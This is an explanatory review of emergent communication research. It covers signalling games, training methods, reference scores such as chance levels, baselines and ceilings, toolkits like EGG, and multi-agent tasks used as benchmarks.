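# Benchmark Environments and Reference Performance in Emergent Communication Research

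## What learned signalling is and why its scores need a reference

Emergent communication is signalling that artificial agents develop while they learn a shared task, with no meanings given in advance. A researcher sets up a task that one agent can solve only with information another agent has, gives them a channel for messages, and trains both to solve it. The messages carry no information at first, but when training works, they come to carry the information the task requires. Researchers call the resulting code an emergent language. The philosopher David Lewis described the basic game in 1969, and experiments with deep neural networks followed in 2016 and 2017 (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024, *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication*). Some researchers in the field want to learn how human language could have arisen, while others want to build machines that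 coordinate better.

### A game with four objects

The smallest useful example has four objects, say a cup, a key, a shoe and a lamp, and four symbols, numbered 1 to 4. In each round a program picks one object at random and shows it to one agent, the sender, which sends a symbol to the other agent, the receiver. The receiver looks at all four objects and picks one. The round succeeds if it picks the object the sender saw. The channel is the set of messages the sender can use, which here has four members. Most published channels are larger because a message can be a string of symbols, so the number of possible messages depends on the vocabulary size and the maximum length.

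Both agents are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. The sender's network turns an object into a probability for each symbol. The receiver's network turns a symbol and a set of candidates into a probability for each candidate. Training changes only the weights, so that more rounds succeed. The language exists only in how the sender's weights map objects to messages, and the program contains no dictionary.

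Before training, symbol 3 means nothing. If the sender happens to emit 3 for the key and the receiver picks the key, training makes both choices a little more likely, and after many rounds 3 stands for the key. In another run it may stand for the lamp. There are 24 ways to pair four symbols with four objects, and all work equally well.

Worse codes can also be stable. Suppose the sender uses symbol 1 for both the cup and the key, 2 for the shoe and 3 for the lamp, while the receiver picks the cup whenever it gets 1 or the unused symbol 4. This pair succeeds on three objects out of four, or 75% of the time. Neither agent can improve the score by changing alone. The receiver could gain the key only by losing the cup, and the sender has no symbol that makes the receiver pick the key. Game theorists call such a state an equilibrium. Signalling games have many of them, and *Provably Optimal Learning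 Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) notes that nothing guarantees convergence to the best one. A trained pair may therefore score below the best the game allows.

### Training through a discrete message

Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which measures the error at the output and works backwards through the network to find how a tiny change in each weight would alter that error. This requires every step in between to respond smoothly, but the sender's last step selects a single symbol. A tiny change in one of the sender's weights nearly always leaves that symbol the same, so the slope is zero, while a larger change makes the choice jump to a different symbol. The sender therefore gets no usable slope. The receiver is easy to train because its error varies smoothly with its own weights.

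REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, does without the slope through the message. The sender draws a symbol at random according to its probabilities, the round plays out, and the sender receives a reward R, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. The update rests on an identity:

gradient of the expected reward = average of [ R × gradient of log π(m | x) ]

Here π(m | x) is the probability that the sender gives to message m when it sees object x. The right-hand side needs only the sender's own probabilities and the reward, so the program can estimate it by playing rounds. Take a sender with one adjustable score per symbol, all equal, so that each symbol has probability 0.25. It sees the key, sends 3, and the receiver picks the key. With a learning rate of 1, that single update raises the probability of sending 3 for the key from 0.25 to about 0.48. After a failed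 round the reward is 0 and nothing changes. The estimate is right on average but very noisy, since a lucky guess earns the same reward as a good signal. Rita, Michel and colleagues (2024), in *Language Evolution with Deep Learning*, advise large batches of rounds and subtracting the average reward from each reward, so that failures push probabilities down as well. (Reinforcement learning researchers call the subtracted number a "baseline", which has nothing to do with the baseline systems discussed below.)

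The Gumbel-softmax approximation keeps backpropagation and softens the message instead. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, begin with a known way to draw a random symbol: add a random number gᵢ, from what statisticians call the Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each symbol's probability pᵢ, and take the symbol with the largest total. They then replace "take the largest" with a smooth function:

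yᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ) / τ)

The result is a blend, such as nine parts symbol 3 and one part everything else, which varies smoothly with the sender's weights, so the receiver's error can be propagated back to the sender. A temperature τ near zero makes the blend almost a single symbol but the gradients noisy, while a high τ gives steady gradients but a message that hardly resembles a symbol. The usual variant, the "straight-through" estimator, sends one whole symbol forward and uses the blend only to compute gradients in the backward pass. Its gradient is somewhat biased, but the agents train on the same kind of message they use when tested.

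The choice of training method can change the score. Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, trained pairs of agents to pick one photograph out of 128, using a vocabulary of 10,000 symbols and messages of up to 14 symbols. Because this allows about 10⁵⁶ full-length messages, they expected noisy estimates from REINFORCE. REINFORCE usually took five times as many updates to converge as the straight-through method and reached lower success, except with one-symbol messages, where it did better. When they trained on blends of symbols and tested with discrete symbols, success fell by up to 20%, because a blend of real numbers can hold far more information than a symbol.

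Rita and colleagues regard Gumbel-softmax as less realistic than REINFORCE, because the exact error passes from receiver to sender as if the two were "mentally connected". *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (2026) trains the sender with REINFORCE, using the negative of the receiver's error as a graded reward instead of 1 or 0. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026) uses Gumbel-softmax and caps the size of the gradients to handle its instabilities. Two groups can therefore run the same game with the same networks and get different scores solely because they used different training methods.

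### Reference scores

Experiments on these games nearly always report a success rate, the share of rounds in which the receiver was right. To read one, a researcher needs other scores on the same task:

- The chance level is the score of a receiver that guesses without a message.
- The no-channel baseline is the score of agents that train on the same task but cannot send messages.
- A baseline system is a plain, well-documented pair of agents whose score a new design has to beat.
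- The ceiling is the best score that any code of the allowed size could reach, or the score that agents reach when they see everything.

Two papers can both report 60% even though the agents in one communicate far more successfully than those in the other. If the receiver chooses between two candidates, guessing gives 50%, so a pair would reach 60% if the message identified the target in only one round out of five and the receiver guessed in the rest. If the receiver chooses among a hundred candidates, guessing gives 1%, so the message has to identify the target in nearly six rounds out of ten.

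Even the chance level can be misleading. If one object in the two-candidate game is the right answer 60% of the time, a receiver that always picks it scores 60% without any message, and only the no-channel baseline would reveal this. In the hundred-candidate game, 60% is the best possible score if the candidates are always the same hundred objects and the sender may use only one symbol from a vocabulary of 60, because no code can then tell more than 60 objects apart.

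Some papers do report a reference. *From Signals to Structure* (2026), a study of agents built on large language models, gives chance accuracy as 0.25 because the receiver always chooses among four candidates. Calculating chance from the eight objects in the world would give 0.125. An oracle like the one in *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* can provide a ceiling. It has the same encoder as the sender and compares the two inputs directly, without communicating. The paper uses it to pretrain the sender, but how well it does also indicates how much of the task can be solved when information doesn't have to pass through a message.

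### The size and habits of the field

Reviews of the field show why references are often missing. In *Towards More Human-like AI Communication*, Brandizzi (2023) described the broad aim as an artificial language that comes to resemble human language, and found that work on the best-known game had mostly analysed the language that emerged from the game. He chose his papers by following citations, so his review is a better guide to what researchers cared about than to how many there were.

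For their review *Emergent Language*, Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024) searched six databases in June 2024 and collected 539 papers. They discarded 327, many of them about 5G, networking and radio, and kept 181 as squarely on the subject. Of these, 86 use a discrimination game, in which the receiver picks from candidates as in the example above, 32 use a reconstruction game, in which it must rebuild the object from the message, and 45 place the agents in a grid world, where they also move about (a paper can count under several types). Output peaked at 41 papers in 2020 and had dropped to 16 by 2023. The reviewers suspect that the end of a dedicated workshop series and the pull of large language models both contributed.

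In Boldt and Mortensen's review of 245 papers, the most common contribution, made by 116 papers, was to show that some variable in the environment affects some variable in the language. Compositionality, the property that a message's meaning follows from the meanings of its parts, was next with 46. The review found that measures of whether one emergent language is better than another were "mostly absent". Because nearly half the papers report a relation within their own set-up, few of the resulting numbers can be compared directly.

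The most recent review, *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026), covers about ten years of work. Of the 34 main studies in its table, 31 use some version of the signalling game. In 18, the agents see only symbolic objects, which are lists of ready-made attributes such as colour and shape, not images. Sixteen of the 34 studies train with straight-through Gumbel-softmax and 11 with REINFORCE, and most of the rest combine methods or try several. Bailey, Child and Weyde report that most of the interesting recent results come from models with fewer than 6 million parameters, which run on an ordinary desktop computer.

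Anyone who doubts a baseline score can retrain the baseline in their own office. But Bailey and colleagues warn that small models and simple environments may limit how far the conclusions generalize. The same limit applies to baselines, so if a design performs best on symbolic objects, that doesn't show how well it would perform on photographs.

### Two uses of a standard task

Researchers use a standard task both to compare architectures and to test claims about the language that emerges. These uses need different reference scores.

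To judge whether a new sender or receiver solves the task better than an existing one, researchers need the score of a baseline system trained on the same objects, with the same channel and the same number of candidates. The chance level and the ceiling give only the range of scores. Boldt and Mortensen (2024), in *ELCC*, a collection of 73 files of messages from trained agents, suggest comparing more elaborate systems with the plain signalling game in EGG, a widely used programming toolkit. That game uses the simplest possible objects and standard networks, so a difference in score is easier to trace to whatever the newer system added. In the experience of Rita and colleagues, the choice of network matters less than the task, the data and the training objective, and they recommend basic networks for anyone comparing methods.

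Task success doesn't show that agents have developed something like a human language, because they can do well with messages that look nothing like one. Boldt and Mortensen ran every file in their collection through XferBench, a benchmark that scores a set of messages by how well pretraining on it prepares a small language model for human languages. The worst-scoring file came from a navigation game and consisted largely of the same two symbols repeated. The agents that produced it had still succeeded at their task more than 90% of the time, which is a strong result when comparing architectures. To judge whether the messages resemble human language, one has to compare their XferBench score with those of real human text and of a model with no pretraining.

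## The signalling games used as standard tasks

Most reference scores in the field come from some form of the signalling game. Researchers choose what the objects are, what each agent sees, how the receiver answers and how much the sender can say, and each choice changes what a score means.

### From Lewis to neural networks

In *Convention* (1969), Lewis used the signalling game to explain how signals can have meaning when nobody has assigned them one. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) summarizes his point as the claim that a signal means nothing beyond the convention the sender and receiver settle into.

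Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, had neural networks play the game with photographs as the objects. In each round a program drew two photographs from a set covering 463 everyday concepts, such as cats, apples and cars. Both agents saw both photographs, but only the sender knew which was the target. The sender sent a single symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100, the receiver chose a photograph, and both agents earned a reward of 1 if it was the target.

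Havrylov and Titov's game, with its 128 photographs and strings of symbols, also differed in showing the sender only the target. According to *ReferentialGym* (Denamganaï and Walker, 2020), other researchers soon made strings the standard.

Boldt and Mortensen attribute the game's popularity to its simplicity. A researcher can vary one thing at a time with few side effects, and can train the sender and receiver as a single network with a discrete bottleneck, which avoids the difficulties of reinforcement learning.

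### What the receiver has to do

Suppose each object has four attributes, such as shape, colour, size and position, and each attribute takes one of four values, giving 256 possible objects. The receiver needs all four values in a reconstruction game, but a partial description can be enough in a discrimination game because the receiver only has to tell the target from the distractors (the wrong candidates).

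The difference is large. If the sender's messages give only shape and colour, 16 objects fit each message, and a receiver that has to rebuild the whole object gets it right one time in 16, or about 6%. In a discrimination game the same messages do much better, because a random distractor has only a one-in-16 chance of fitting the description. If the program draws distractors independently and the receiver guesses among the candidates that fit, then

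success rate = (1 − (1 − p)ᵈ) / (d × p)

where d is the number of candidates, including the target, and p is the chance that a random object fits the message. With three distractors this gives 91%, and with nine it gives 76%. A sender that leaves out half of every object can therefore look excellent when there are few distractors.

The word "reconstruction" is also ambiguous. In some papers the receiver's error is the distance between its answer and the target, so a close answer is penalized less than a distant one. In others the receiver assigns a probability to every possible object, and only the probability of the exact target counts. *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues, 2024) calls the second kind "global discrimination", because the receiver is in effect choosing from a list of all the objects. Scoring each attribute separately is more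 like the first kind, since a receiver that gets three attributes out of four right has a lower error than one that gets none right. Anyone comparing two reconstruction scores should first check which error measure each one uses.

### Which distractors the receiver faces

Similar distractors make the game harder. If all three distractors in the example share the target's shape and colour, the 91% success rate falls to 25%, the same as guessing. Denamganaï and Walker describe a 2018 experiment by Lazaridou and others who chose distractors according to how often things occur together in the world, so a goat appeared more often with sheep and cows than with bikes. The agents needed more data to learn, and the structure of their language changed.

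When data come with class labels, such as the digit in a picture of handwriting, the distractors largely determine what the messages describe. Ben Zion and colleagues worked out two cases. If the distractors always come from other classes, one message per class is enough for perfect accuracy, so digits need only ten messages. If the distractors all come from the target's own class, a message that means "seven" doesn't help a receiver choose among sevens, and the best messages will describe something like slant or thickness. A pair that succeeds at this harder game will probably have a code that people find less natural.

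### What each agent sees

A sender that also sees the distractors can tailor its message to them. Lazaridou and colleagues tried two network designs for the sender. The simpler one used only two symbols, even when it had 100 available, and the pair still succeeded in 99% of rounds. Two symbols are enough if the sender signals a comparison, such as which of the two photographs looks more like a living thing, and the two symbols did roughly separate living from non-living things. If the sender saw only the target, two symbols would allow a success rate of about 75% at most, because in half the rounds the distractor would share the target's symbol and the receiver would have to guess. Success with a tiny vocabulary can therefore come from the sender seeing the distractors, so scores from the two set-ups aren't directly comparable.

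The receiver may see the same picture as the sender or another picture of the same kind of thing. Using the same picture is easier, but it lets the agents rely on details that people would not consider meaningful. Ben Zion and colleagues point to a 2018 experiment by Bouchacourt and Baroni in which a code learned in a discrimination game worked extremely well on images of random noise.

Lazaridou and colleagues tried to rule out such codes by showing the agents different members of a class, so that the sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier. The agents still coordinated. To test whether the symbols had become more meaningful, the researchers measured purity, the share of objects that belong to the most common category among those given the same symbol. Purity rose in all four configurations that they tested both with and without this change. However, its lead over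 a random assignment of symbols rose in only one configuration and fell in the other three, so the evidence that the change makes codes more natural is weak. The change also makes a low score harder to interpret, because the message may have been poor or one agent may have failed to recognize the dog.

A few games also let the receiver reply. In the multi-step variant that Brandizzi lists, the receiver can ask for more information before it chooses, and the round ends when it picks a target or runs out of steps. The score depends on the receiver's questions as well as the sender's descriptions.

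### Artificial objects or images

A network receives an attribute-value object as a row of zeros and ones, with a single 1 marking the value of each attribute. Each of the 256 objects above is a row of 16 numbers. The researcher knows how many objects exist, how often each appears and how far apart any two are, and can enlarge the set.

Boldt and Mortensen note that image data are continuous and uneven, with some kinds of scene much more common than others, and they link that unevenness to features of human language such as its bias towards describing warm colours. In most of the image games described here, the agents receive the output of a pretrained vision network rather than raw pixels. Two groups that use different vision networks are therefore playing different games, even with the same photographs.

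### How much the sender can say

With V symbols and messages of exactly L symbols, the sender has Vᴸ possible messages. Four symbols and a length of two give 16 messages, so even perfect agents can score at most the 91% calculated above for the example game. Four symbols and a length of four give 256, exactly one message per object. Ten symbols and a length of ten give ten billion, so the agents can use dozens of messages for the same object without lowering their score.

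Published vocabulary sizes often include a symbol that ends the message, which reduces the number of distinct messages. With ten symbols, one of them the end symbol, and a maximum length of two, there are 100 possible pairs but only 91 distinct messages, because the receiver ignores everything after the end symbol.

A larger channel doesn't necessarily slow learning. Havrylov and Titov were surprised to find that agents trained with the straight-through method needed fewer updates when they could send longer messages. With REINFORCE, they found no clear relation between message length and learning speed. But a large channel makes the structure of the messages harder to interpret, because nothing forces the sender to reuse symbols systematically. Mu and Goodman (2021), in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, dealt with this by matching the channel's size to the concepts being communicated.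 Their concepts combined five shapes, six colours and the words AND, OR and NOT into formulas of at most five words, so they allowed 14 symbols and a length of five.

### EGG and ReferentialGym

Few researchers need to program these games from scratch. *EGG* (Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues, 2019) presents a PyTorch toolkit for building them, short for "Emergence of lanGuage in Games". The toolkit's first version handled games with a single message from sender to receiver.

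EGG divides an experiment into a sender, a receiver, a game module that passes data and messages between them, and a trainer that adjusts the weights. The toolkit supplies the game module and the trainer. The user supplies the data, the core of each agent's network and the loss, which is the formula for the receiver's error. Ready-made wrappers turn the two networks into agents that communicate in single symbols or strings and train with either REINFORCE or Gumbel-softmax. A researcher can therefore change the training method without rewriting the agents, and easily check whether a difference in score comes from the method. Kharitonov and colleagues also found switching to single symbols useful for debugging, since those games are usually easier to train.

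In the string version, the sender's core network converts the object into a vector, which becomes the starting state of a recurrent network. The recurrent network emits symbols one at a time until it produces the end symbol or reaches the maximum length. A second recurrent network reads the message and passes its final state to the receiver's core network, which produces the answer. When the loss is differentiable, EGG can also train the receiver by backpropagation and use REINFORCE for the sender alone.

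The toolkit's ready-made games include basic reconstruction and discrimination games, a version of the 2016 game by Lazaridou and colleagues, and a game that runs from the command line and needs no programming. In the worked example, the sender sees a handwritten digit and the receiver has to redraw it from a message of at most two symbols. After training, the first symbol mostly indicated the digit. The second sometimes indicated the style, and after one particular first symbol it determined the tilt of the 1 that the receiver drew.

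A user still has to set a good deal:

- the objects, which in the plain games means the number of attributes and of values;
- the number of distractors, in a discrimination game;
- the vocabulary size and the maximum length;
- the type and size of the recurrent networks;
- the training method and, for Gumbel-softmax, the temperature;
- the batch size, the learning rate, the length of training and the random seed.

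Boldt and Mortensen's collection contains 15 corpora from the plain EGG games, and its settings are convenient to copy. For discrimination, they used four attributes with four values each and three distractors, six attributes with six values each and either three or nine distractors, and eight attributes with eight values each and three distractors. They ran each of these settings with three random seeds. For reconstruction, they used the same three sets of objects, a vocabulary of ten symbols and a message length of ten, with one run per set.

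The corpora also indicate roughly how much runs vary. In the smallest discrimination game, which has 256 possible objects, the three runs produced 240, 220 and 187 different messages. In the largest, with nearly 17 million possible objects, each corpus of 10,000 messages contained fewer than 2,800 different ones. With three random distractors, the sender gains little from being more specific.

Researchers have kept using and updating EGG. *Revisiting Populations in Multiagent Communication* (2023) uses a version of it, and Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists an update to the official repository in May 2025.

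ReferentialGym, by Denamganaï and Walker, is the main alternative for work with images. It can turn any labelled image collection into a signalling game, choose distractors by class and show the two agents different pictures from the same class. It also includes measures such as topographic similarity, the correlation between distances among objects and distances among their messages. In 2020, Denamganaï and Walker said it covered more variants than EGG but was much less mature.

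Its vocabulary for describing games may be more useful than its code. A full description includes whether the receiver discriminates or reconstructs, whether the sender sees the distractors, how many agents there are, how long messages can be, how many times the receiver can reply, how the program picks distractors, and whether both agents see the same picture. Lazaridou's and Havrylov's games differ in two of these entries, the sender's view and the message length. If a paper filled in every entry, readers could more easily tell whether its score is comparable with another.

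### Variants that serve as comparison points

Three published variants have open code and appear in Boldt and Mortensen's collection, so a newcomer can compare against them without rebuilding them.

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer*, play the discrimination game with natural images from two collections of everyday scenes, MS-COCO and Conceptual Captions. The agents receive the images as the output of a vision network. The trained sender then writes a large corpus, which is used to pretrain models for human-language tasks. The sender reuses messages more in the larger collection. It produced a different message for each of the 82,783 COCO images, but only about 309,000 different messages for the 2.9 million images in Conceptual Captions, an average of one message for every nine images.

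Mu and Goodman designed their games around a weakness of reference to single objects. A blue circle is always both blue and a circle, so nobody can tell whether the message for it means "blue", "circle" or "blue circle". They therefore asked the sender to communicate about sets. They compared three games:

- In the reference game, both agents see the same pictures, and all the targets are copies of one object.
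- In the set-reference game, both agents still see the same pictures, but the targets are different examples of one concept, such as several red triangles of different sizes.
- In the concept game, the targets are again different examples of one concept, and each agent sees its own set of pictures.

In the version with artificial shapes, each agent receives ten targets and ten distractors. The sender's input labels which are which but doesn't name the concept. Its network averages the targets into one summary and the distractors into another, and produces a message from the two. The receiver then classifies each of its own pictures as a target or a distractor. Chance is therefore 50% in all three games, whatever the number of pictures, so these scores aren't comparable with those from a game in which the receiver picks one of 20 candidates. The 312 concepts include simple ones such as "blue",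 combinations such as "blue OR rectangle", and negations. A fifth of them appear only in testing. A second version uses photographs of 200 bird species.

Accuracy was lower in the set games than in the reference game, but the codes were far more regular. Mu and Goodman measured how unpredictable the message was once the concept was known, so lower values mean more consistent wording. On shapes, the value was 7.3 in the reference game, 3.9 in the set-reference game and 2.4 in the concept game. Topographic similarity also rose as the sets got larger. Giving the agents different pictures of the same object, as Lazaridou and colleagues had done, helped with the birds but not with the shapes. The number of examples seems to matter more than whether the agents see different pictures.

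*Emergent Communication at Scale* (Chaabouni, Strub et al., 2022) replaced the fixed pair with a population, matching a random sender with a random receiver in each round so that no two agents can settle on a private code. The task is a discrimination game with natural images, and the corpora in the collection come from populations with sender-receiver counts of 1–1, 1–10, 10–1, 5–5 and 10–10. Larger groups of people tend to have more systematic languages, but *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (Rita, Strub et al., 2022) confirmed that adding agents alone doesn't reproduce this. A population game is still the natural choice for testing whether a code works outside the pair that invented it.

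### What an optimal code looks like in each game

Ben Zion and colleagues asked what a perfectly trained pair of agents would say in each type of game. When there are fewer messages than objects, each message has to cover a group of objects. They call a code semantically consistent if two random objects that share a message are, on average, closer together than two random objects overall. Equivalently, the average variance within the groups is smaller than the variance of all the objects.

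In a reconstruction game with a distance-based loss, the receiver's best answer to a message m is the average of the objects that share it. Its expected error is then

Σₘ P(m) × Var(objects with message m)

where P(m) is how often the sender uses m. This is the average variance within the groups, the same quantity as in the definition, and also the one that the standard clustering method k-means tries to minimize. So if the sender can produce even one consistent code, every optimal code is consistent.

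In a discrimination game the best receiver gives equal probability to every candidate that fits the message. Its expected error is

Σₘ P(m) × E[log(1 + B)]

where B is the number of distractors that happen to share the target's message. B follows a binomial distribution that depends only on P(m) and on the number of distractors. The formula contains no distance between objects and no information about which objects share a message, only how often the sender uses each one. The minimum comes when the sender uses all messages equally often. A code that assigns objects to messages at random, in equal shares, is therefore as good as any other.

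For example, a sender might have two messages to describe four objects at positions 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line. One code groups 0 with 1 and 10 with 11, and another groups 0 with 11 and 1 with 10. With one distractor drawn at random, both codes succeed 75% of the time. In reconstruction, the first code lets the receiver answer 0.5 or 10.5, with an average squared error of 0.25. Under the second code, both groups average 5.5, so the receiver answers 5.5 for either message and the error is 25.25, the same as with no message.

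The theorem assumes a receiver that can compute any function and training that finds the optimum. It also uses distance between inputs as a measure of similarity in meaning, which is reasonable for attribute-value objects but doubtful for raw pixels. The result for discrimination covers distractors drawn independently and establishes only that some optimal codes are inconsistent, so a real pair of agents may well learn a consistent one. Global discrimination, though many papers call it reconstruction, also lacks the guarantee of consistency because its loss ignores distance too.

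Experiments agree with the theorem in part. Ben Zion and colleagues trained agents on artificial shapes with 40 distractors, using ten symbols and messages of length four. They measured the variance among objects that shared a message and compared it with that of a random code, which kept the number of objects per message but shuffled which objects got which message. The variance was 48% below the random code after reconstruction training and 18% below it after discrimination training, so the discrimination codes were less consistent but not arbitrary. They also used fewer different messages than the reconstruction codes, although in theory discrimination should favour as many as possible. The researchers do not explain this mismatch.

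The reconstruction-trained pairs had the code with the more meaningful groups, but they were less accurate. When both kinds of agents had to pick the target out of 41 candidates, the discrimination-trained pairs were 62% accurate and the reconstruction-trained pairs 32%. Topographic similarity on the same runs was 0.09 for discrimination and 0.34 for reconstruction.

A discrimination score is therefore good evidence about how much information gets through but poor evidence about what the messages mean. A distance-based reconstruction game is the better default for claims about meaning. However, merging 0 with 1 barely increases the receiver's error in that game, so the agents have little reason to tell near neighbours apart. If those fine distinctions matter, the discrimination game with similar distractors tests them directly.

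### Matching the game to the question

| Research question | Suitable game | What to hold fixed or check |
|---|---|---|
| Does a new architecture get more information across than a standard one? | Plain EGG discrimination or reconstruction game | Objects, distractors, channel and training method |
| Do similar objects get the same or similar messages? | Reconstruction with a distance-based loss | Whether distance matches similarity in meaning |
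| Can the agents tell near-identical objects apart? | Discrimination with similar distractors | How the program picks the distractors |
| Do messages express general concepts? | Concept game of Mu and Goodman | Chance is 50%, and accuracy will be lower than for single objects |
| Does the code work outside the pair that invented it? | Population game of Chaabouni and colleagues | Number of senders and of receivers |
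| Does a result hold for realistic input? | Natural-image game of Yao and colleagues | The pretrained vision network |

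## Tasks in which agents also move, negotiate or vote

In a signalling game, the sender only sends messages and the receiver only responds to them. In the tasks below, agents also drive, hunt, bargain or vote, usually over many steps, and messages are just one way to earn more reward. Scores are harder to interpret because agents can often do fairly well while ignoring each other's messages.

### One agent guides another

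The speaker-listener task is the closest to a signalling game. It is part of the Multi-Agent Particle Environment (MPE), a set of small two-dimensional worlds in which agents move among landmarks. The speaker can't move, but it sees which landmark is the goal. The listener can move, but it learns about the goal only through a channel of size three (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026, *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*). In MPE's reference task, both agents move and talk, each sees the other's goal, and the channel has size ten. In both tasks the agents share a reward that falls with distance from the goals, so there is no clear line between success and failure.

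Unger and Bruni (2020), in *Generalizing Emergent Communication*, built a guidance task on BabyAI, a set of grid worlds in which an agent follows simple English instructions. The receiver sees only the cell it occupies and the one it faces, while the sender sees the whole grid but can't act in it. Only the receiver gets the instruction, such as "go to the red ball", so when the grid holds several objects, the sender doesn't know which one the receiver must reach. In harder versions, the receiver must open a door, or find a key and unlock it.

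The sender speaks once every n steps. Unger and Bruni varied n from 1 to 64. An episode lasts at most 64 steps, so n = 64 means a single message. The receiver earns the reward from the environment. The sender's reward is the receiver's estimate, after reading the message, of its future reward.

The success rate is nearly useless in this task, since a receiver that wanders around without messages can find the object every time. Unger and Bruni therefore measured the number of steps per episode and compared it with that of agents without messages and that of a receiver that sees the whole grid. The next section covers these two bounds in general. With frequent messages, the agents took nearly as few steps as the receiver with the full view. As messages became rarer, their step counts moved towards those of the agents without messages.

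The corpus that scored worst on XferBench came from this task. The agents that produced it had a high success rate, but agents can reach 100% on this task without sending messages, so the success rate alone doesn't show that the messages helped.

An earlier BabyAI experiment, *Mastering emergent language* (2019), also trained one agent to guide another. New agents relied on the guidance less as training went on.

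Boldt and Mortensen include a simpler navigation task in their collection. A blind receiver starts at a random point in an open space, and the sender, which sees the receiver's position relative to the goal, sends one symbol per step. This task and the one from Unger and Bruni account for 38 of the collection's 73 corpora.

### Every agent sees a part

In other tasks no agent has the full picture, and all of them can talk.

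In Traffic Junction, cars enter a crossing from several sides, and each sees only its surroundings. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2026) uses ten cars, with a penalty of 0.01 to discourage standing still and a penalty of 10 for a collision. It reports the average team reward, while *MUTE* (Zuo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a win rate for the same task, so their results are not directly comparable. Pina and colleagues also use Lumberjacks, in which four agents have to cut down 12 trees, each of which needs between one and four agents at the same time.

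Hallway tests timing. *M2I2* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with four agents in separate corridors of 4, 6, 8 and 10 cells. Each agent starts at a random cell, sees only its own position, and can step left, step right or stay. The episode ends as soon as any agent reaches the goal. The team earns 1 if all four arrive at the same moment and 0 otherwise.

MASIA, a method whose agents send messages at every step, had a win rate in Hallway 98.6 percentage points higher than that of QMIX, a standard algorithm without messages. QMIX therefore won at most 1.4% of its episodes. Silent agents could in principle win every time, so this gap doesn't prove that the task needs communication. If the episode is long enough and each agent can count steps, all four can plan to reach the goal at step 10. An agent three cells away would wait seven steps and then walk. QMIX evidently didn't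 learn such a plan.

In most of these experiments, the agents send each other lists of real numbers, not symbols. The results are therefore evidence about the tasks, but they aren't fair reference scores for agents that have to communicate in symbols.

Wolff, Mayer and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional Emergent Language in Situated Environments*, study agents that communicate with symbols in two tasks. In Multi-Agent Pong, two agents try to stop two balls. Each sees the balls but not the other agent, so both may go for the same ball. In Collectors, two agents gather targets that appear at random places and expire after a countdown. In both tasks, catching a ball or target earns a reward of 1, while missing one gives both agents −1 and ends the episode. At every step, each agent sends a message of up to three symbols in Pong or four in Collectors, and the other agent reads it one step later.

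Wolff and colleagues designed the tasks so that agents could do moderately well without messages but needed messages to do very well. Agents without a channel levelled off at a reward of about 25 in Pong and 10 in Collectors. With a channel, they passed 100 in Pong and reached up to 40 in Collectors. Longer messages made no difference in Pong but slowed learning in Collectors.

### Riddles, bargains and votes

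The switch riddle gives its agents a single bit of shared memory. Each day a guard picks a prisoner at random and takes them to a room with a light bulb, which the prisoner may switch on or off. Nobody outside the room sees the bulb. A prisoner in the room may also announce that everyone has now been there. If that is true, the whole group wins, and if not, the whole group loses. Jakob Foerster and colleagues made the riddle a task for neural networks in 2016. A prisoner who ignores the bulb can simply wait until everyone has probably visited, so silent agents don't necessarily score badly. (The "Switch" task that Pina and colleagues use is a different one, in which two agents must take turns in a corridor too narrow for both.)

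In most of these tasks the agents have the same goal, but in negotiation their goals can conflict. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao et al., 2018) had two agents divide a pool of items over several turns, each knowing only its own valuation of the items. The agents could make proposals, which had a fixed meaning in the game, and send free messages, which committed them to nothing. Selfish agents, each scored on the value of its own share, managed to bargain with proposals but couldn't make good use of the free messages, while agents that shared a reward could.

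In the game Werewolf, a few werewolves hide among a group of villagers. The werewolves know everyone's role, while each villager knows only its own role and the number of werewolves. The players vote each day on whom to execute, and the werewolves kill at night. The villagers win if they execute the last werewolf, and the werewolves win once they equal the villagers in number. In *RLupus* (Brandizzi, Grossi and Iocchi, 2021), every player broadcasts a signal to all the others before the vote. Signals affect the game only by influencing votes. One side learns, while the other follows a fixed, hand-written strategy.

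Brandizzi and colleagues report how often the villagers won with different channels:

| Channel | Possible signals | Villagers' win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.4% |
| One symbol, two values | 2 | 19% |
| One symbol, nine values | 9 | 21% |
| Nine symbols, two values each | 512 | 45% |
| Nine symbols, nine values each | about 387 million | 19% |

Even a one-bit channel made the villagers win about four times as often. The largest channel did no better than the smallest, although it could express everything the 512-signal channel could, so the agents must have failed to learn to use it well. The win rates also depend on the hand-written opponents, and equally good communicators would win less often against stronger ones.

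### What the extra steps add and cost

Because the agents act over time, a message can report something that has just changed, and what one agent says depends on what has happened so far. In Boldt and Mortensen's example, a sender names the room the receiver is in. The receiver will probably still be there at the next step, so the next message is easy to predict. The messages in one episode are therefore not independent samples, unlike those in a signalling game. Two-way communication also lets agents divide up the work, for example by settling who takes which ball.

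Agents can also stay silent or ignore messages. Wolff and colleagues found that their agents relied on messages only at certain moments, which they tested by replacing messages with noise. In Pong with one-symbol messages, episodes lasted an average of 844 steps without noise. Noise at steps where the receiver's actions hardly depended on the message reduced this to 803, while noise at the other steps reduced it to 444. Wolff and colleagues found this surprising because sending messages carried no penalty. Their agents sent a message at every step, so they learned when to use messages rather than when to send them.

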